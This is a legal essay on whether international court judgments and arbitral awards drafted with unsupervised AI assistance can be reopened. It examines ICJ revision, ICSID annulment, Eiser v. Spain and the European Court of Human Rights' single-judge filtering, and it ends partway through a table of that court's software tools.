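# Should Final International Decisions Made with Algorithmic Assistance Stay Final?

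## What finality and human supervision mean in international decisions

International courts and arbitral tribunals decide disputes between states, between states and foreign investors, and between individuals and governments. Their decisions are usually binding immediately, and the losing side has little or no opportunity to appeal. Some of these bodies have begun to use algorithmic assistance, meaning software that sorts, scores, summarises, drafts or recommends while a human formally decides.

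Suppose a mining company wins an arbitration claim against a state, and the three arbitrators sign an award of $200 million. Eight months later, a former assistant to the tribunal tells the state's lawyers that a generative AI program wrote the section on damages and chose the discount rate, the percentage used to convert the mine's future profits into a sum payable today. He says none of the arbitrators checked it. A different rate might have halved the award. Can the state reopen the case, and should the law let it?

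### Finality, res judicata and functus officio

Finality means that a decision binds the parties and that they can contest it only by a route the law provides. Later doubt about one of the decision's premises is not enough by itself to undo it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, applied this rule strictly in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. Serbia asked the judges to reconsider a 1996 ruling that the Court had jurisdiction, arguing that Serbia had not been a member of the United Nations when the case began and so could not have been a party before the Court. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), the judges held that they did not need to examine the objection because the 1996 ruling had settled the matter.

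Res judicata ("a matter adjudicated") is the principle that the same parties may not litigate again what a court has finally decided between them. The parties, the object (what the claimant asks for) and the legal ground must all be the same, though this alone is not enough. In the ICJ's *Delimitation of the Continental Shelf* (2016), Colombia relied on this principle, arguing that a 2012 judgment had already rejected Nicaragua's claim to a wider seabed. Nicaragua answered that the Court had declined to rule on the point. The judges held that they had to establish what the earlier judgment had definitively settled, and that they might have to read its operative clause (the part containing the orders) in light of its reasoning. Because a judgment's reasons can determine how much of a dispute is closed, it matters who or what wrote them.

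Functus officio ("having performed the office") describes a decision-maker whose power over a case ended when the decision was given. Nowrot (2023), in *Post-Award Remedies in International Investment Arbitration*, explains that arbitrators normally reach this state when they render the award and can no longer revisit it. The parties can revive that authority by a further agreement, as Mallesons' *When is an arbitrator's job done* notes, but a winner rarely has a reason to agree. A tribunal that reopens its award anyway risks a court finding that it exceeded its mandate. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Australian Arbitration Week Recap* (2021) quotes Gary Born, who wrote a standard treatise, on courts that have made this finding. As a national example, the New York City Bar Association (2023) describes United States courts that barred arbitrators from correcting anything in a final award beyond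 clerical, typographical or computational errors. The arbitrators in the mining case could therefore have no power to change the discount rate, even if they regretted it.

### Five ways to touch a closed decision

Lawyers sometimes use "review" for all of the following, although the five routes lead to different people and offer different results.

| Route | Who decides | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
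| Appeal | A higher court or appellate body | The outcome, for errors of law and sometimes of fact |
| Revision | Normally the body that gave the decision | The outcome, in the light of a decisive fact unknown at the time |
| Annulment (or setting aside) | A court or committee separate from the tribunal | The validity of all or part of the decision, without a new ruling on the merits |
| Correction of clerical errors | The tribunal that gave the decision | Words and figures that misstate what the tribunal meant |
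| Refusal of enforcement | A court in the country where the winner tries to collect | The decision's effect in that country |

Correction is the narrowest of these remedies. In investment cases surveyed by Nowrot, tribunals have corrected wrong names, misquotations and arithmetical mistakes in the value of future cash flows. A correction can change the amount awarded by a large sum, but only to make the award express what the arbitrators had decided. Tribunals have refused requests to change the method of calculating damages. In the mining case, the tribunal could correct a multiplication error but not a badly chosen discount rate.

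The difference between annulment and appeal matters more, because it determines which complaints about software can succeed. The clearest statement comes from the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank body that administers many arbitrations between investors and states. Aron Broches, who chaired the drafting meetings for its founding convention in 1964, described mistakes of law and fact as a risk inherent in arbitration, for which the drafters provided no appeal. ICSID's *Updated Background Paper on Annulment* (2024) records that government experts then voted 17 to 8 against allowing annulment for a "manifestly incorrect application of the law". A losing party must instead show one of five defects: an improperly constituted tribunal, a manifest excess of powers, corruption of an arbitrator, a serious departure from a fundamental rule of procedure,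 or a failure to state reasons. A complaint that the program chose the wrong rate resembles an appeal, while a complaint that nobody on the tribunal chose the rate at least resembles a ground for annulment. Even if the annulment succeeds, the losing party does not win the case, and either side may take the dispute to a new tribunal.

A party that misses a deadline can lose a remedy before its grounds are considered. According to ICSID's *Post-Award Remedies*, a party has 45 days from the award to request a correction and 120 days to seek annulment, with extra time only if it alleges corruption. After eight months, the state in the example has missed both deadlines. It can still request revision, because that deadline is 90 days from the discovery of the new fact, up to three years from the award. The state would have to show that the fact could decisively affect the award and that it was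 not negligent in failing to discover it earlier. The test leaves open whether unsupervised software is such a fact.

Refusal of enforcement differs from the other four because it leaves the decision standing. The New York Convention, a 1958 treaty that covers most international arbitral awards, obliges national courts to enforce foreign awards but lets them refuse on limited grounds. Lexology's *Revision, Interpretation and Correction of Awards and Supplementary Decisions* groups non-recognition under that treaty with revision and annulment as the ways to overcome the substance of a final award. But a refusal in one country does not stop the winner from seeking enforcement in another. ICSID awards are not subject to this check because member states have undertaken to treat the sums awarded as if their own courts had ordered them. A state may still invoke immunity from execution, which shields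 certain state assets from seizure regardless of whether the award was sound. UNCTAD's *Binding Force and Enforcement* treats this immunity as a separate subject.

(Two further remedies, interpretation and the supplementary decision, let a tribunal clarify what it decided or answer a question it overlooked. Neither lets it change its mind.)

### Why international decisions are harder to reopen

A litigant who loses in a national court of first instance can usually appeal. If the judge relied on a bad machine-written analysis, the appeal court can correct the result without finding out who or what wrote the analysis. Most international bodies have no court above them. Under Article 60 of the *Statute of the International Court of Justice*, a judgment is "final and without appeal". ITLOS's *Interpretation and Revision of Judgments* gives the same rule for the International Tribunal for the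 Law of the Sea, whose judgments are open only to interpretation and revision. In Verfassungsblog's *Automating International Human Rights Adjudication in Strasbourg and Beyond* (2025), the legal scholars Veronika Fikfak and Laurence Helfer observe that the decisions of international human rights bodies are, with rare exceptions, final and unreviewable, even though these bodies are the last resort for people whom national courts have failed.

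Consent is another limit. The ICJ can hear a case against a state only if that state has accepted its jurisdiction, and arbitrators draw their powers from the parties' agreement. A losing state can therefore take a complaint about software only to a court that a treaty, rule or agreement already empowers to hear it. The winner has little incentive to consent afterwards.

National courts seldom review these decisions. Founding treaties and agreements with host states generally give international organisations immunity from suit in those courts, and the ICJ's judges have diplomatic immunities when on the Court's business. However, outside the ICSID system, courts at the seat of an arbitration (the place whose law governs the proceedings) can set awards aside, so a commercial award made in Paris or Singapore is more open to challenge than an ICJ judgment.

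Secrecy adds a practical difficulty. The ICJ's Statute requires a judgment to state its reasons but keeps the judges' deliberations secret, so the parties cannot see how the judges arrived at those reasons. This secrecy protects frank discussion among the judges, but now that software is used internally, it may also hide that they never discussed some point.

### From digitising files to predicting outcomes

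The phrase "the tribunal used AI" covers activities that have almost nothing in common. On Verfassungsblog, Fikfak and Helfer distinguish six functions that automated tools could perform in human rights cases:

- turning paper files into digital text;
- applying fixed rules, such as a filing deadline;
- guiding staff and judges through decision steps and suggesting precedents;
- summarising and translating documents;
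- grouping similar complaints;
- predicting the outcome, for example whether a state has violated a treaty.

They endorse digitisation, rule-based checks at registration and the grouping of repetitive cases. They firmly oppose automating the prediction of violations, a task they want to leave to human adjudicators. They accept tools that produce recommendations, provided that humans remain free to accept, reject or modify those recommendations.

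Even a program that predicts nothing can take over some of the decision-maker's judgment. Checking a deadline requires no judgment if everyone agrees on the dates. But if the parties dispute when the period began, someone has to weigh evidence, and a program with a fixed rule will have resolved the dispute before a human knows it exists. Summaries raise the same problem in a milder form, because a judge who reads only the summary cannot weigh a fact that the program left out. Grouping complaints becomes a problem when one in a batch of five hundred differs from the rest in the respect that matters. A workable test is whether the output replaces something the decision-maker would otherwise have to assess, and whether she could still notice a mistake in it.

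Drafting is not listed separately among the six functions. It probably belongs close to prediction, because a draft award contains a proposed result and choices about which evidence counts and which arguments deserve an answer. An arbitrator who dictates her conclusions and uses a program to polish the prose gives up very little of her judgment. The finished award might look the same if she asked the program what to conclude, but she would then come close to delegation, which means letting another person or a machine exercise judgment that the parties or the law entrusted to her personally.

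### What makes supervision meaningful

Whether assistance has turned into delegation depends largely on what the human did with the output. The human's position in the process is a poor guide to the quality of the supervision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the standard taxonomy of positions: a human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The arbitrators in the mining case are clearly in the loop, since no award exists until they sign it. But *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person who has to click "approve" on every decision, and does so without genuine judgment, does not become an overseer.

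Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, a class that includes some uses in the administration of justice. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads the article as requiring more than a person's presence, since that person must be able to interpret the output, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny), override the system and stop it. The Act does not govern procedure at the ICJ or in ICSID tribunals, so here it offers a standard for judging human supervision but no remedy.

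The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights contains no express duty of human oversight. Negotiators removed a right to human review that had appeared in early drafts. Amoroso (2026) notes in *Human oversight as a procedural safeguard* that the convention's explanatory report still gives oversight as an example of what effective safeguards "should" include. He argues that states must provide such oversight anyway, under their general duty to limit foreseeable risks to human rights. That inference is reasonable, but an express rule would give a party firmer grounds for reopening a decision.

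Together, these sources support defining meaningful human supervision as supervision by a person who has the information, time, competence and authority to reject the software's output, and who uses all four.

Besides the result, the reviewer needs to know what drove it, how confident the system was and where the system tends to fail. She needs this information when she makes the decision, along with the underlying evidence to check the result against. Amoroso treats intelligible output as a precondition of the power to override, because a person cannot sensibly reject output she does not understand. The reviewer also needs time, which is part of what *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) calls the feasibility of intervening. Feasibility also depends on the mental effort required and on how often she must step in. A reviewer with forty files a day, for example, cannot spend an hour checking each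 one.

Competence requires knowledge of both the subject matter and the ways the system fails. A specialist in investment law may know nothing about how a language model goes wrong, and an engineer who does know may be unable to spot a bad valuation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on cases in which the system's answer is known to be wrong. Even reviewers with the formal power to reject an answer lose authority in practice if overriding the machine slows their output and their superiors count output, or if the institution records human errors more harshly than machine errors.

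Unlike the other four elements, the last one, actual use, concerns the reviewer's conduct. The other four can all be in place while she simply signs. Her agreement with the software does not prove that she simply signed, since a careful reviewer of a good tool will agree with it most of the time.

The mining award shows that an arbitrator can sign a decision even when human supervision has failed on every count. One arbitrator received the program's damages figure without the assumptions behind it, in a draft that reached her two hours before the deadline. She had never valued a mine, and nobody had told her how the program fails. She could not reject the figure alone, because the tribunal had agreed that it would stand unless all three members objected. She also did not read the damages section. The award still carries her signature and looks like any other.

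### Used, supervised, decisive

The assistant's disclosure seems to be a single accusation, but it contains three claims, and each needs its own proof.

Evidence that the tribunal used a tool might come from an admission, file records or traces in the text, such as citations to cases that do not exist. Showing that it used one establishes little by itself, because the tool could be a translation program or a program that picks the discount rate.

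The evidence of whether a human meaningfully supervised the tool is in the arbitrators' drafts, notes and exchanges with each other, which are confidential. On Verfassungsblog, Fikfak and Helfer propose that litigants should at least learn which type of tool assisted with a substantive decision in their case and whether the tribunal accepted, modified or rejected its recommendation. This would establish whether a tool was used, but only partly show whether a human supervised it, since a tribunal could accept a recommendation either after careful thought or by reflex.

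Under the requirement that lawyers call materiality, a decision can be disturbed only if the defect could have affected the result. Revision includes this requirement, because the new fact must be decisive. If the arbitrators never checked the discount rate but both sides' experts had proposed the same one, the arbitrators failed to supervise that part of the calculation, but the award would probably have been the same. A conscientious arbitrator can also review a program's calculation line by line, miss an error and sign an award that is wrong by 100 million dollars. That mistake would be decisive even though the calculation was properly supervised, and under the ICSID rules the losing state would have to accept it.

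## Revision and annulment at the International Court of Justice and in investment arbitration

Article 60 of the ICJ's Statute lets a losing state ask the Court to interpret the judgment. The state can seek a different result only through revision under Article 61, whose drafters had in mind the kind of fact that is found in an archive years later. A complaint that a judge let a program write part of the judgment has to meet the terms of Article 61.

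### What a state has to show

The judges list the conditions of Article 61 in the International Court of Justice's *Application for Revision of the Judgment of 11 July 1996* (2003):

- the state has discovered a fact;
- the fact is "of such a nature as to be a decisive factor";
- neither the Court nor the state asking for revision knew the fact when the Court gave its judgment;
- the state's ignorance was not due to negligence;
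- the state applies within six months of the discovery;
- the state applies within ten years of the judgment.

If any condition is not met, the judges dismiss the application and need not consider the others. If all are met, the Court declares the application admissible and then, in a second round, considers whether to change the result. It may also order the applicant to comply with the original judgment first, so a state that lost territory might have to hand it over before arguing that it should have kept it.

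The International Court of Justice must check for itself whether the conditions for revision are met, even if the other party accepts the application. The Court said so in *Application for Revision of the Judgment of 11 September 1992* (2003), where El Salvador argued that Honduras had implicitly accepted its application.

Mujuzi (2025), in *The International Court of Justice's Jurisdiction to Review Its Judgments*, traces the wording of the revision rule to the drafting of the Statute of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, and earlier versions were looser. In 1920 Denmark proposed to allow revision for a new fact that "may have influenced the decision". An early draft also required that the fact be unknown to the Court and the applicant at the end of the preliminary proceedings, which Mujuzi takes to mean the close of the pleadings. The final text requires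 a decisive fact that was unknown to them when the Court gave judgment.

Both changes matter for judgments written with the help of software. Judges do most of their drafting after the pleadings close, so under the early draft the Court could not have known at the cut-off date how a judge would later write his share of the judgment. Under the final text, the judge knows by the relevant date how he wrote it. A machine-written draft could also easily have influenced a decision without being decisive.

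### How past applications fared

Tunisia made the first application for revision. In 1982 the Court had drawn the first part of the boundary between the Tunisian and Libyan continental shelves (the seabed off each coast) along a line about 26 degrees east of north, partly because both states' oil concessions appeared to follow such a line. Tunisia then obtained the exact coordinates of a Libyan concession and found that its edge ran at just under 25 degrees, so the concessions did not line up as the judgment suggested.

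The International Court of Justice's *Application for Revision and Interpretation of the Judgment of 24 February 1982* (1985) gives two reasons for rejecting Tunisia's request for revision. The first is that Tunisia was negligent, because it could have found the coordinates during the original case. Libya had a public petroleum register, and a consulting firm had obtained the data in 1976. Tunisia said it had asked Libya for the information without success, but the judges answered that it should then have used other lawful means.

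The judges also held that the coordinates were not decisive, although they did not strictly need to decide this. The concessions were one of several considerations, along with the direction of the coast and the position of the land border. With the right coordinates, the judges might have worded the 1982 judgment more precisely, but they would have drawn the same line. The decision was unanimous (Geiß 2003).

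Yugoslavia applied for revision of the same 1996 ruling on jurisdiction that Serbia later challenged, without success, in the proceedings that ended in 2007. Yugoslavia argued that its admission to the United Nations as a new member in November 2000 showed that it had not been a party to the Court's Statute in 1996. The judges found, by ten votes to three, that there was no new fact. The admission came more than four years after the ruling, and the supposed facts about 1996 were legal conclusions that Yugoslavia drew from the admission.

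El Salvador's application failed because the facts it relied on were not decisive. In 1992 a chamber of the Court (a smaller panel of judges) had rejected El Salvador's claim that the border with Honduras followed an old bed of the river Goascorán. Ten years later El Salvador brought scientific and historical evidence that the river had abruptly changed course. It also produced copies of an eighteenth-century chart and expedition report from a library in Chicago. The new chamber held, by four votes to one, that it did not matter whether the river had moved, because the 1992 decision rested on El Salvador's conduct in the nineteenth century. The Chicago documents matched the versions already in the record and, if anything, supported the old judgment.

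Judge Paolillo dissented. He thought the 1992 chamber had ruled against El Salvador because El Salvador could not prove that the river had moved, and had mentioned the earlier history only as an additional argument. If he was right, the new evidence concerned the main ground for the decision. So five judges, reading the same published reasons, could not agree on what an earlier panel had based its decision on. This disagreement matters for a state that complains of a machine-written passage, because the state has to show what the passage contributed to the result.

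In February 2017, Malaysia asked the International Court of Justice to revise its 2008 judgment on the ownership of Pedra Branca, a small island also claimed by Singapore. Malaysiakini reports that Malaysia relied on three documents recently declassified by the United Kingdom, including internal correspondence of Singapore's colonial authorities from 1958. The two states agreed to drop the case before the Court ruled on the application. The Court's *Application for Revision of the Judgment of 23 May 2008* (2018) announced the case's removal from its list in June 2018.

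A request for revision on Bosnia's behalf in the same month of 2017 did not become a case. A lawyer who had represented Bosnia in the genocide proceedings filed it a few days before the ten-year deadline, but the Court took no action because Bosnia's three-member presidency had never decided to apply. The EJIL Blog's *Applications for Revision of the International Court of Justice Judgments* defends that outcome on the ground that revision starts a new case, so the lawyer's old appointment did not cover it.

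No application for revision under Article 61 had succeeded by late 2025. Mujuzi counts three judgments under the article, all of which ended at the admissibility stage. The Permanent Court never used its own version of the article. Three judgments are a small sample, and they are better evidence of how high the threshold is than of how the Court would treat machine drafts, because none concerned a judge's conduct.

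### An unread machine draft, four years later

At the ICJ, a small committee of judges normally drafts the judgment, and the full bench then goes through it in two readings. Suppose State A loses a maritime boundary case there, and four years later a former employee of the Court gives it computer logs. The logs show that one member of the drafting committee had a language model write twelve pages on the relevant coastline and forwarded them to his colleagues without opening the file.

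State A can meet the deadlines. Four years is well inside the ten-year limit, and State A has six months from the discovery to apply. The winning state may argue that the six months began earlier, perhaps with a newspaper rumour about the judge. But the Court's rules require an application to set out the particulars of the new fact, and a rumour would hardly supply those. Given Bosnia's experience, State A should still make sure that the right authority has approved the application.

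The judge forwarded the pages before the Court gave judgment, so State A also has a fact in the required sense and avoids Yugoslavia's problem. It would face that problem if it relied instead on a rule against machine drafting that the Court adopted two years after the judgment. The winning state might argue, as Honduras did against El Salvador, that revision requires a new fact and not just new evidence of an old one. The chamber did not rule on this argument. It seems weak here because the logs prove a fact that State A had never alleged or suspected, that the judge left the pages unread.

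Negligence is harder to predict. Tunisia lost on this condition because it could have found the information in a register. The judges' deliberations are secret under the Statute, and it would be odd to blame a state for failing to discover them. State A's position is weaker if the judgment itself contained a clue. If one of the twelve pages cites a case that does not exist, State A's lawyers could have discovered this in an afternoon. Under the 1985 judgment, a state is expected to investigate what it has an interest in knowing, so State A would look careless if it had left the citation unchecked for four years.

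### Did the Court already know?

The fact must have been unknown to the Court as well as to State A. The judge knew what he had done. If his knowledge counts as the Court's, no state could obtain revision because of something a judge did knowingly, even if he concealed it.

The 1985 judgment treats the Court as aware of every fact established by the material in the case file, which all the judges and both parties could read, even if the Court's judgment does not mention that fact. The judges did not say that the file was the only possible source of the Court's knowledge, because Tunisia's case did not raise the question. But their approach fits the apparent purpose of the condition, which is to stop a losing state from bringing back something the judges had already seen. In the example, fourteen of the fifteen judges saw the twelve-page draft but did not know that their colleague had not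 read it, and they assumed that he endorsed it.

On this reading State A passes, though it would fail if the other judges had known and not objected. This is a little perverse, because revision could be available when one judge secretly relied on a program but not when all fifteen agreed to leave the drafting to one, which is plainly worse.

The drafters could have left this condition out. According to a judge's opinion published by IHRDA, an African human rights organisation, the revision rule of the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights requires only that the party did not know of the new evidence. The opinion contrasts this with Article 61 and the rule for the court of the West African community ECOWAS, which both require that the court did not know of it either. The European Court of Human Rights has the same requirement in its own revision rule. Under the African Court's wording,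 State A could skip the argument about what the judge knew.

### Decisive for what?

The condition that the fact be decisive is the more serious obstacle and would probably defeat State A's application. Tunisia, Yugoslavia and El Salvador all relied on facts about the dispute itself: the edge of an oil concession, membership of the United Nations, and the course of a river. The judges could therefore ask what difference each fact would have made to the earlier ruling. But the Court learns nothing about the coastline from the fact that a judge did not read twelve pages. If the other fourteen judges had known, they would presumably have sent the pages back and asked him to do the work, and the Court might then have drawn the same boundary.

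State A can answer that Article 61 requires a decisive factor but does not specify what it must be decisive for, and that a fact about the judges can decide a case. Suppose the vote was eight to seven and the judge was in the majority. If he had studied the file, he might have voted the other way, in which case State A would have won.

This argument depends on when the judge formed his view. At the ICJ, judges normally exchange written notes on the case and deliberate before the committee starts drafting, so a majority exists before anyone writes the judgment. A program used at the drafting stage is therefore more likely to have shaped the reasons than the result. State A would have a stronger case if the logs showed that the program had also written the judge's note and that he had voted as it suggested without reading the pleadings. Even that would not help much after a vote of fourteen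 to one.

El Salvador's case raises another difficulty. If the judgment rests on two independent grounds and the machine wrote only one, the other still supports the result. The winning state would argue that the judgment had such a second ground, and Judge Paolillo's dissent suggests how hard it can be to disprove this from the text alone. The judges could perhaps settle the question from memory, but they cannot reveal their deliberations. The Court itself also hears applications for revision, so the judge who sent the unread pages might be on the bench unless he stood aside.

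State A might look for an actual mistake in the twelve pages. If the program treated a reef as an island and so moved the boundary by forty miles, that mistake could certainly be decisive. But the charts showing the reef were in the case file, and under the 1985 judgment the Court is presumed to have known what was in the file, so the reef is not a new fact. State A would still have the unread draft, which is new but not clearly decisive.

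State A could try to combine the two by arguing that the presumption that judges know the file makes sense only if they read it, and that the logs show one judge did not read the relevant part. This argument has some force, but an ordinary misreading, with no software involved, has the same effect as an unread page. Accepting the argument would therefore invite every losing state to claim that the judges had overlooked a document. That would come close to allowing an appeal, which Article 60 excludes. The Court has never admitted an application for revision, and it is unlikely to start with one that would have this consequence.

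### Revision and annulment under the ICSID Convention

The ICSID Convention of 1965 offers both revision and annulment. Its revision rule, Article 51, closely follows the ICJ's. Annulment under Article 52 concerns how the tribunal acted rather than what it did not know.

| | ICJ revision (Article 61) | ICSID revision (Article 51) | ICSID annulment (Article 52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the applicant must show | A decisive new fact | A new fact that decisively affects the award | One of five defects |
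| Who must have been ignorant of it | The Court and the applicant | The tribunal and the applicant | No such condition |
| Who decides | The Court | The original tribunal if possible, otherwise a new one | A separate committee of three |
| Time limit | Six months from discovery, ten years from judgment | 90 days from discovery, three years from the award | 120 days from the award; for corruption, 120 days from discovery and at most three years from the award |
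| Position after four years | Still open | Closed | Closed |

Revision under Article 51 would not help the state in the mining case. Its request is in time, but the fact must have been unknown to the tribunal, and all three arbitrators knew that the damages figure came from a program. State A could meet this requirement by arguing that the Court did not know what one judge had kept secret, but the state in the mining case cannot, because no arbitrator hid the program from the others.

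Annulment fits the complaint better than revision, though some of its five grounds fit badly. Corruption, for example, normally means something like taking a bribe, which does not describe an arbitrator who uses a program to save time.

Failure to state reasons, as committees apply it, is of limited use for challenging an award whose reasoning came from a machine. In *MINE v. Guinea* (1989), an early annulment decision, the committee held that an award meets the requirement if a reader can follow the tribunal from point A to point B and on to its conclusion, even if the tribunal made a mistake on the way. A language model can usually produce a text that passes this test. A party can rely on the ground when the machine's text contradicts itself or skips a step, but not merely because a machine did the reasoning.

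Manifest excess of powers is a more fitting ground. The parties gave three named people the power to decide, and under the Convention the tribunal decides by a majority of its members. If a program decided instead, the arbitrators arguably used their power in a way nobody had authorised. However, committees generally understand "manifest" to mean obvious, and an excess discovered only through a former assistant's account and forensic analysis of computer files may not qualify.

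The best remaining ground looks like a serious departure from a fundamental rule of procedure. ICSID's 2022 arbitration rules allow the tribunal's secretary to assist at its deliberations but exclude any other person unless the tribunal decides otherwise and notifies the parties. A program is not a person, so the rule does not literally apply, but it raises the same concern that parties should know who takes part in deciding their case. A state could also rely on the more basic rule that arbitrators must consider the parties' arguments before they decide. An arbitrator who never read the damages section and did no damages analysis of her own did not consider the parties' arguments on damages.

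The state would still have to show that the departure was serious, and committees have disagreed about what counts as serious. In *MINE v. Guinea*, the committee required a departure substantial enough to deprive a party of the protection that the rule was meant to give. In *Wena v. Egypt* (2002), the committee asked whether the breach had led the tribunal to a result substantially different from the one it would otherwise have reached. An unread damages section probably meets the first test. To meet the second, the state has to show what the arbitrators would have awarded if they had done the work themselves, which is close to the problem State A had in The Hague.

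### Eiser v. Spain

The fifth ground, that the tribunal was not properly constituted, succeeded together with the procedural ground in *Eiser v. Spain*. In 2017 a tribunal ordered Spain to pay €128 million to investors in solar power plants after Spain cut its renewable energy subsidies. Spain learned after the award that the arbitrator chosen by the investors had a long professional relationship with their damages expert, which he had not disclosed. As a lawyer in other cases, he had worked with the expert and the expert's firm, partly while the Eiser case was under way.

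In June 2020 the annulment committee cancelled the whole award. It asked whether Spain had raised the matter promptly, whether a reasonable observer who knew the facts would doubt the arbitrator's impartiality, and whether the problem could have had a material effect on the award. The third question makes the decision relevant to hidden AI use. The other two arbitrators had no connection with the expert, and the award was unanimous, so the investors could argue that Spain would have lost anyway. The committee did not accept this, because one arbitrator can influence the others in deliberations and Spain had lost the chance of a decision by three impartial people.

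If a committee took the same approach to an unread machine draft, the state would not have to prove that the award would have been different. It would only have to show that the draft could have affected the discussion, and a damages section with a ready-made figure would very probably meet that test. The arbitrator's knowledge would not count against the state either. In *Eiser* the arbitrator knew about the relationship all along, and his silence strengthened Spain's case. At the ICJ, a judge's silence could at best leave State A's position unharmed.

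The analogy is weaker in other respects. Eiser was about bias, and a language model has no long-standing professional relationship with one side's expert, though a tool supplied or configured by the investors' law firm might come close. An arbitrator who signs unread pages may be impartial but has failed to decide. The Convention requires arbitrators who can be relied on to exercise independent judgment, and a lawyer could argue that someone who leaves the judgment to a program lacks that quality. But this argument stretches a rule about who may sit on a tribunal to cover how a member behaved on one occasion, which the procedural ground covers more directly.

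ICSID arbitrators must declare professional relationships that might cast doubt on their independence, so the arbitrator in *Eiser* had broken an obligation that existed before the case began. The Convention contains no equivalent obligation to declare the use of software. An annulment committee would therefore first have to decide that the parties were entitled to know, and to distinguish a tool used to correct grammar from one used to set damages.

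*Eiser* is therefore a useful precedent on how much effect a hidden defect must have had, but a poor one on what the defect is. A state with good evidence that a damages section went unread should probably plead serious departure first and cite *Eiser* for the standard of materiality.

A state would have to apply for annulment quickly. Spain did so within the 120-day limit. The state in the mining case learned of the program too late to seek annulment, the only remedy that fits its complaint. State A could still apply after four years, but only for revision.

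## Mass rejections at the European Court of Human Rights

Most people who complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg receive a short decision by one judge, in largely standard wording and with no appeal. A state that loses at the ICJ, by contrast, receives a long reasoned judgment, which its lawyers can search for weaknesses. The Strasbourg court hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, normally after the applicant has tried every remedy at home. According to its *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026), it decided 38,573 applications in 2025, of which single judges decided 27,488 (about 71%), and had 53,450 pending at the end of the year.

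### From the application form to the single judge

The Registry, the Court's staff of more than 700 lawyers and administrators, first checks that the application form is complete. In 2025 it closed 8,300 files without sending them to a judge, 93% of them for not meeting Rule 47, which lists what an application must contain. Applicants whose files it closes this way can send a new form, but only within four months of the final national decision.

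A Registry lawyer then sorts the complete applications. Those that look clearly inadmissible go to a single judge, and the rest go to a committee of three judges or a chamber of seven. Of the 31,800 applications that reached this stage in 2025, the Registry marked 22,750 for a single judge. Some applications are inadmissible for a simple reason, such as a missed deadline. Others are "manifestly ill-founded", meaning that they show no sign of a violation. The lawyer has to form a view of a complaint's merits to call it ill-founded.

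Klaudiusz Ryngielewicz, who directs filtering at the Registry, described the next steps in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of presentations of speakers in the exchange of views* (2026). The lawyer reviews each complaint in the form, along with the supporting documents and national decisions, and enters her conclusions in a "single judge module" in the Court's case database. The module uses these entries to draft a decision with standardised reasons, and in exceptional cases she can add reasons specific to the case. A workflow program sends the draft for checking and then to the judge.

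The single judge cannot be the one elected for the country the complaint is against. Mattias Guyomar, the Court's French president, used to be the single judge for complaints against Ukraine. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Q&A with President Guyomar and Registrar Tsirli*, he said that the Registry does a huge amount of preparatory work, and that the judge checks its proposal and decides whether to follow it. A judge who has doubts can send the case to a panel.

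Article 27 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a single judge reject an application only where this is possible "without further examination", and makes that decision final. A party can ask the Grand Chamber of 17 judges to rehear a case only after a chamber judgment, so an applicant rejected by a single judge cannot request a rehearing there.

The member states introduced this procedure in 2010 because the Court could not keep up with its caseload. The backlog has fallen by two thirds from around 160,000 cases some fifteen years ago, and an applicant now waits three to six months on average for a single judge's decision. However, the European Court of Human Rights' *Statistics* (2026) show 59,800 applications pending at the end of October 2026, 12% more than in January.

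### What the applicant receives

The applicant receives the decision in English or French, along with a letter in her own language. The letter informs her that the judge has decided, that she cannot appeal and that the Court will not translate the decision.

The reasons given for rejection are usually standard formulas, sometimes with a reference to case law. The member states asked for fuller reasons in 2015, and Guyomar called the current practice a compromise between efficiency and transparency. Judges who wrote individual reasons for 27,000 hopeless cases would have less time for cases that deserve a full hearing.

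This is a fair point about hopeless cases, but an applicant with a good case receives the same kind of decision. Suppose a teacher complains that a national court upheld her dismissal without hearing her main witness, and the single judge finds no appearance of a violation. She cannot tell from that formula whether the judge read the witness's statement and thought it irrelevant, or whether the Registry lawyer overlooked it on page 60 of the file. She also cannot tell whether the lawyer picked the formula because the module offered nothing closer.

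### How long a judge could spend on each case

The Court does not publish how long its judges spend on single-judge cases, but a rough calculation gives the order of magnitude. The Court had 45 judges at the time of the Q&A, and probably not all of them decide single-judge cases. Anne Louise Bormann, for example, has taken over Guyomar's old role for Ukraine and also covers Russia, according to the Court's *List of Single Judges appointed by the President under Rule 27A* (2026). If all 45 judges took part, each would have decided about 611 such cases in 2025.

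If a judge works 220 eight-hour days a year, the average time per case depends on the share of that time spent on single-judge work, and that share is unknown.

| Share of working time | Minutes per case, 45 judges | Minutes per case, 30 judges |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 6 |
| 10% | 17 | 12 |
| 20% | 35 | 23 |
| 100% | 173 | 115 |

The last row is only an upper limit, because the same judges also delivered 914 judgments in 2025, many of them long. A share of 10 to 20% seems plausible, which gives an average of 12 to 35 minutes.

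In that time a judge can read a draft decision and a short note and open a document or two. She usually cannot read the whole file, which is sometimes in a language she does not know. The rule that bars a single judge from examining complaints against her own country protects impartiality, but it also makes her rely more on the Registry's account of the case.

The time spent on each application varies a lot around this average. A judge may need only two minutes for an application that arrived a year late, which would leave an hour for a harder one. The calculation also covers only the judge's time, and the judge mainly supervises the Registry's lawyers. The lawyer who enters the data is best placed to notice a mistake by the software because she has the file in front of her, but the Court's statistics do not show how long she spends on it. The share of proposals that single judges refuse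 to follow (the override rate) would be more informative, but the Court's annual analysis does not include it. Even a very low rate would not prove that judges rarely check the proposals.

### Which software the Court uses

The Registry distinguishes automation (programs that follow fixed rules) from AI (programs that learn from data). It has used automation for more than two decades. The table lists the main tools relevant to cases, as speakers described them to the Council of Europe in May 2026.

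| Tool | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Single-judge module and workflow | In use | Drafts the decision from the lawyer's entries and generates the letter |
| Module for repetitive cases | In use | Groups similar cases, calculates compensation, generates decisions and judgments |
| Template catalogue | In use | Produces letters and legal documents from some 2,300 templates in 40 languages |
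| Neural machine translation | Translators have been testing it since 2022 | Produces first drafts of translations |
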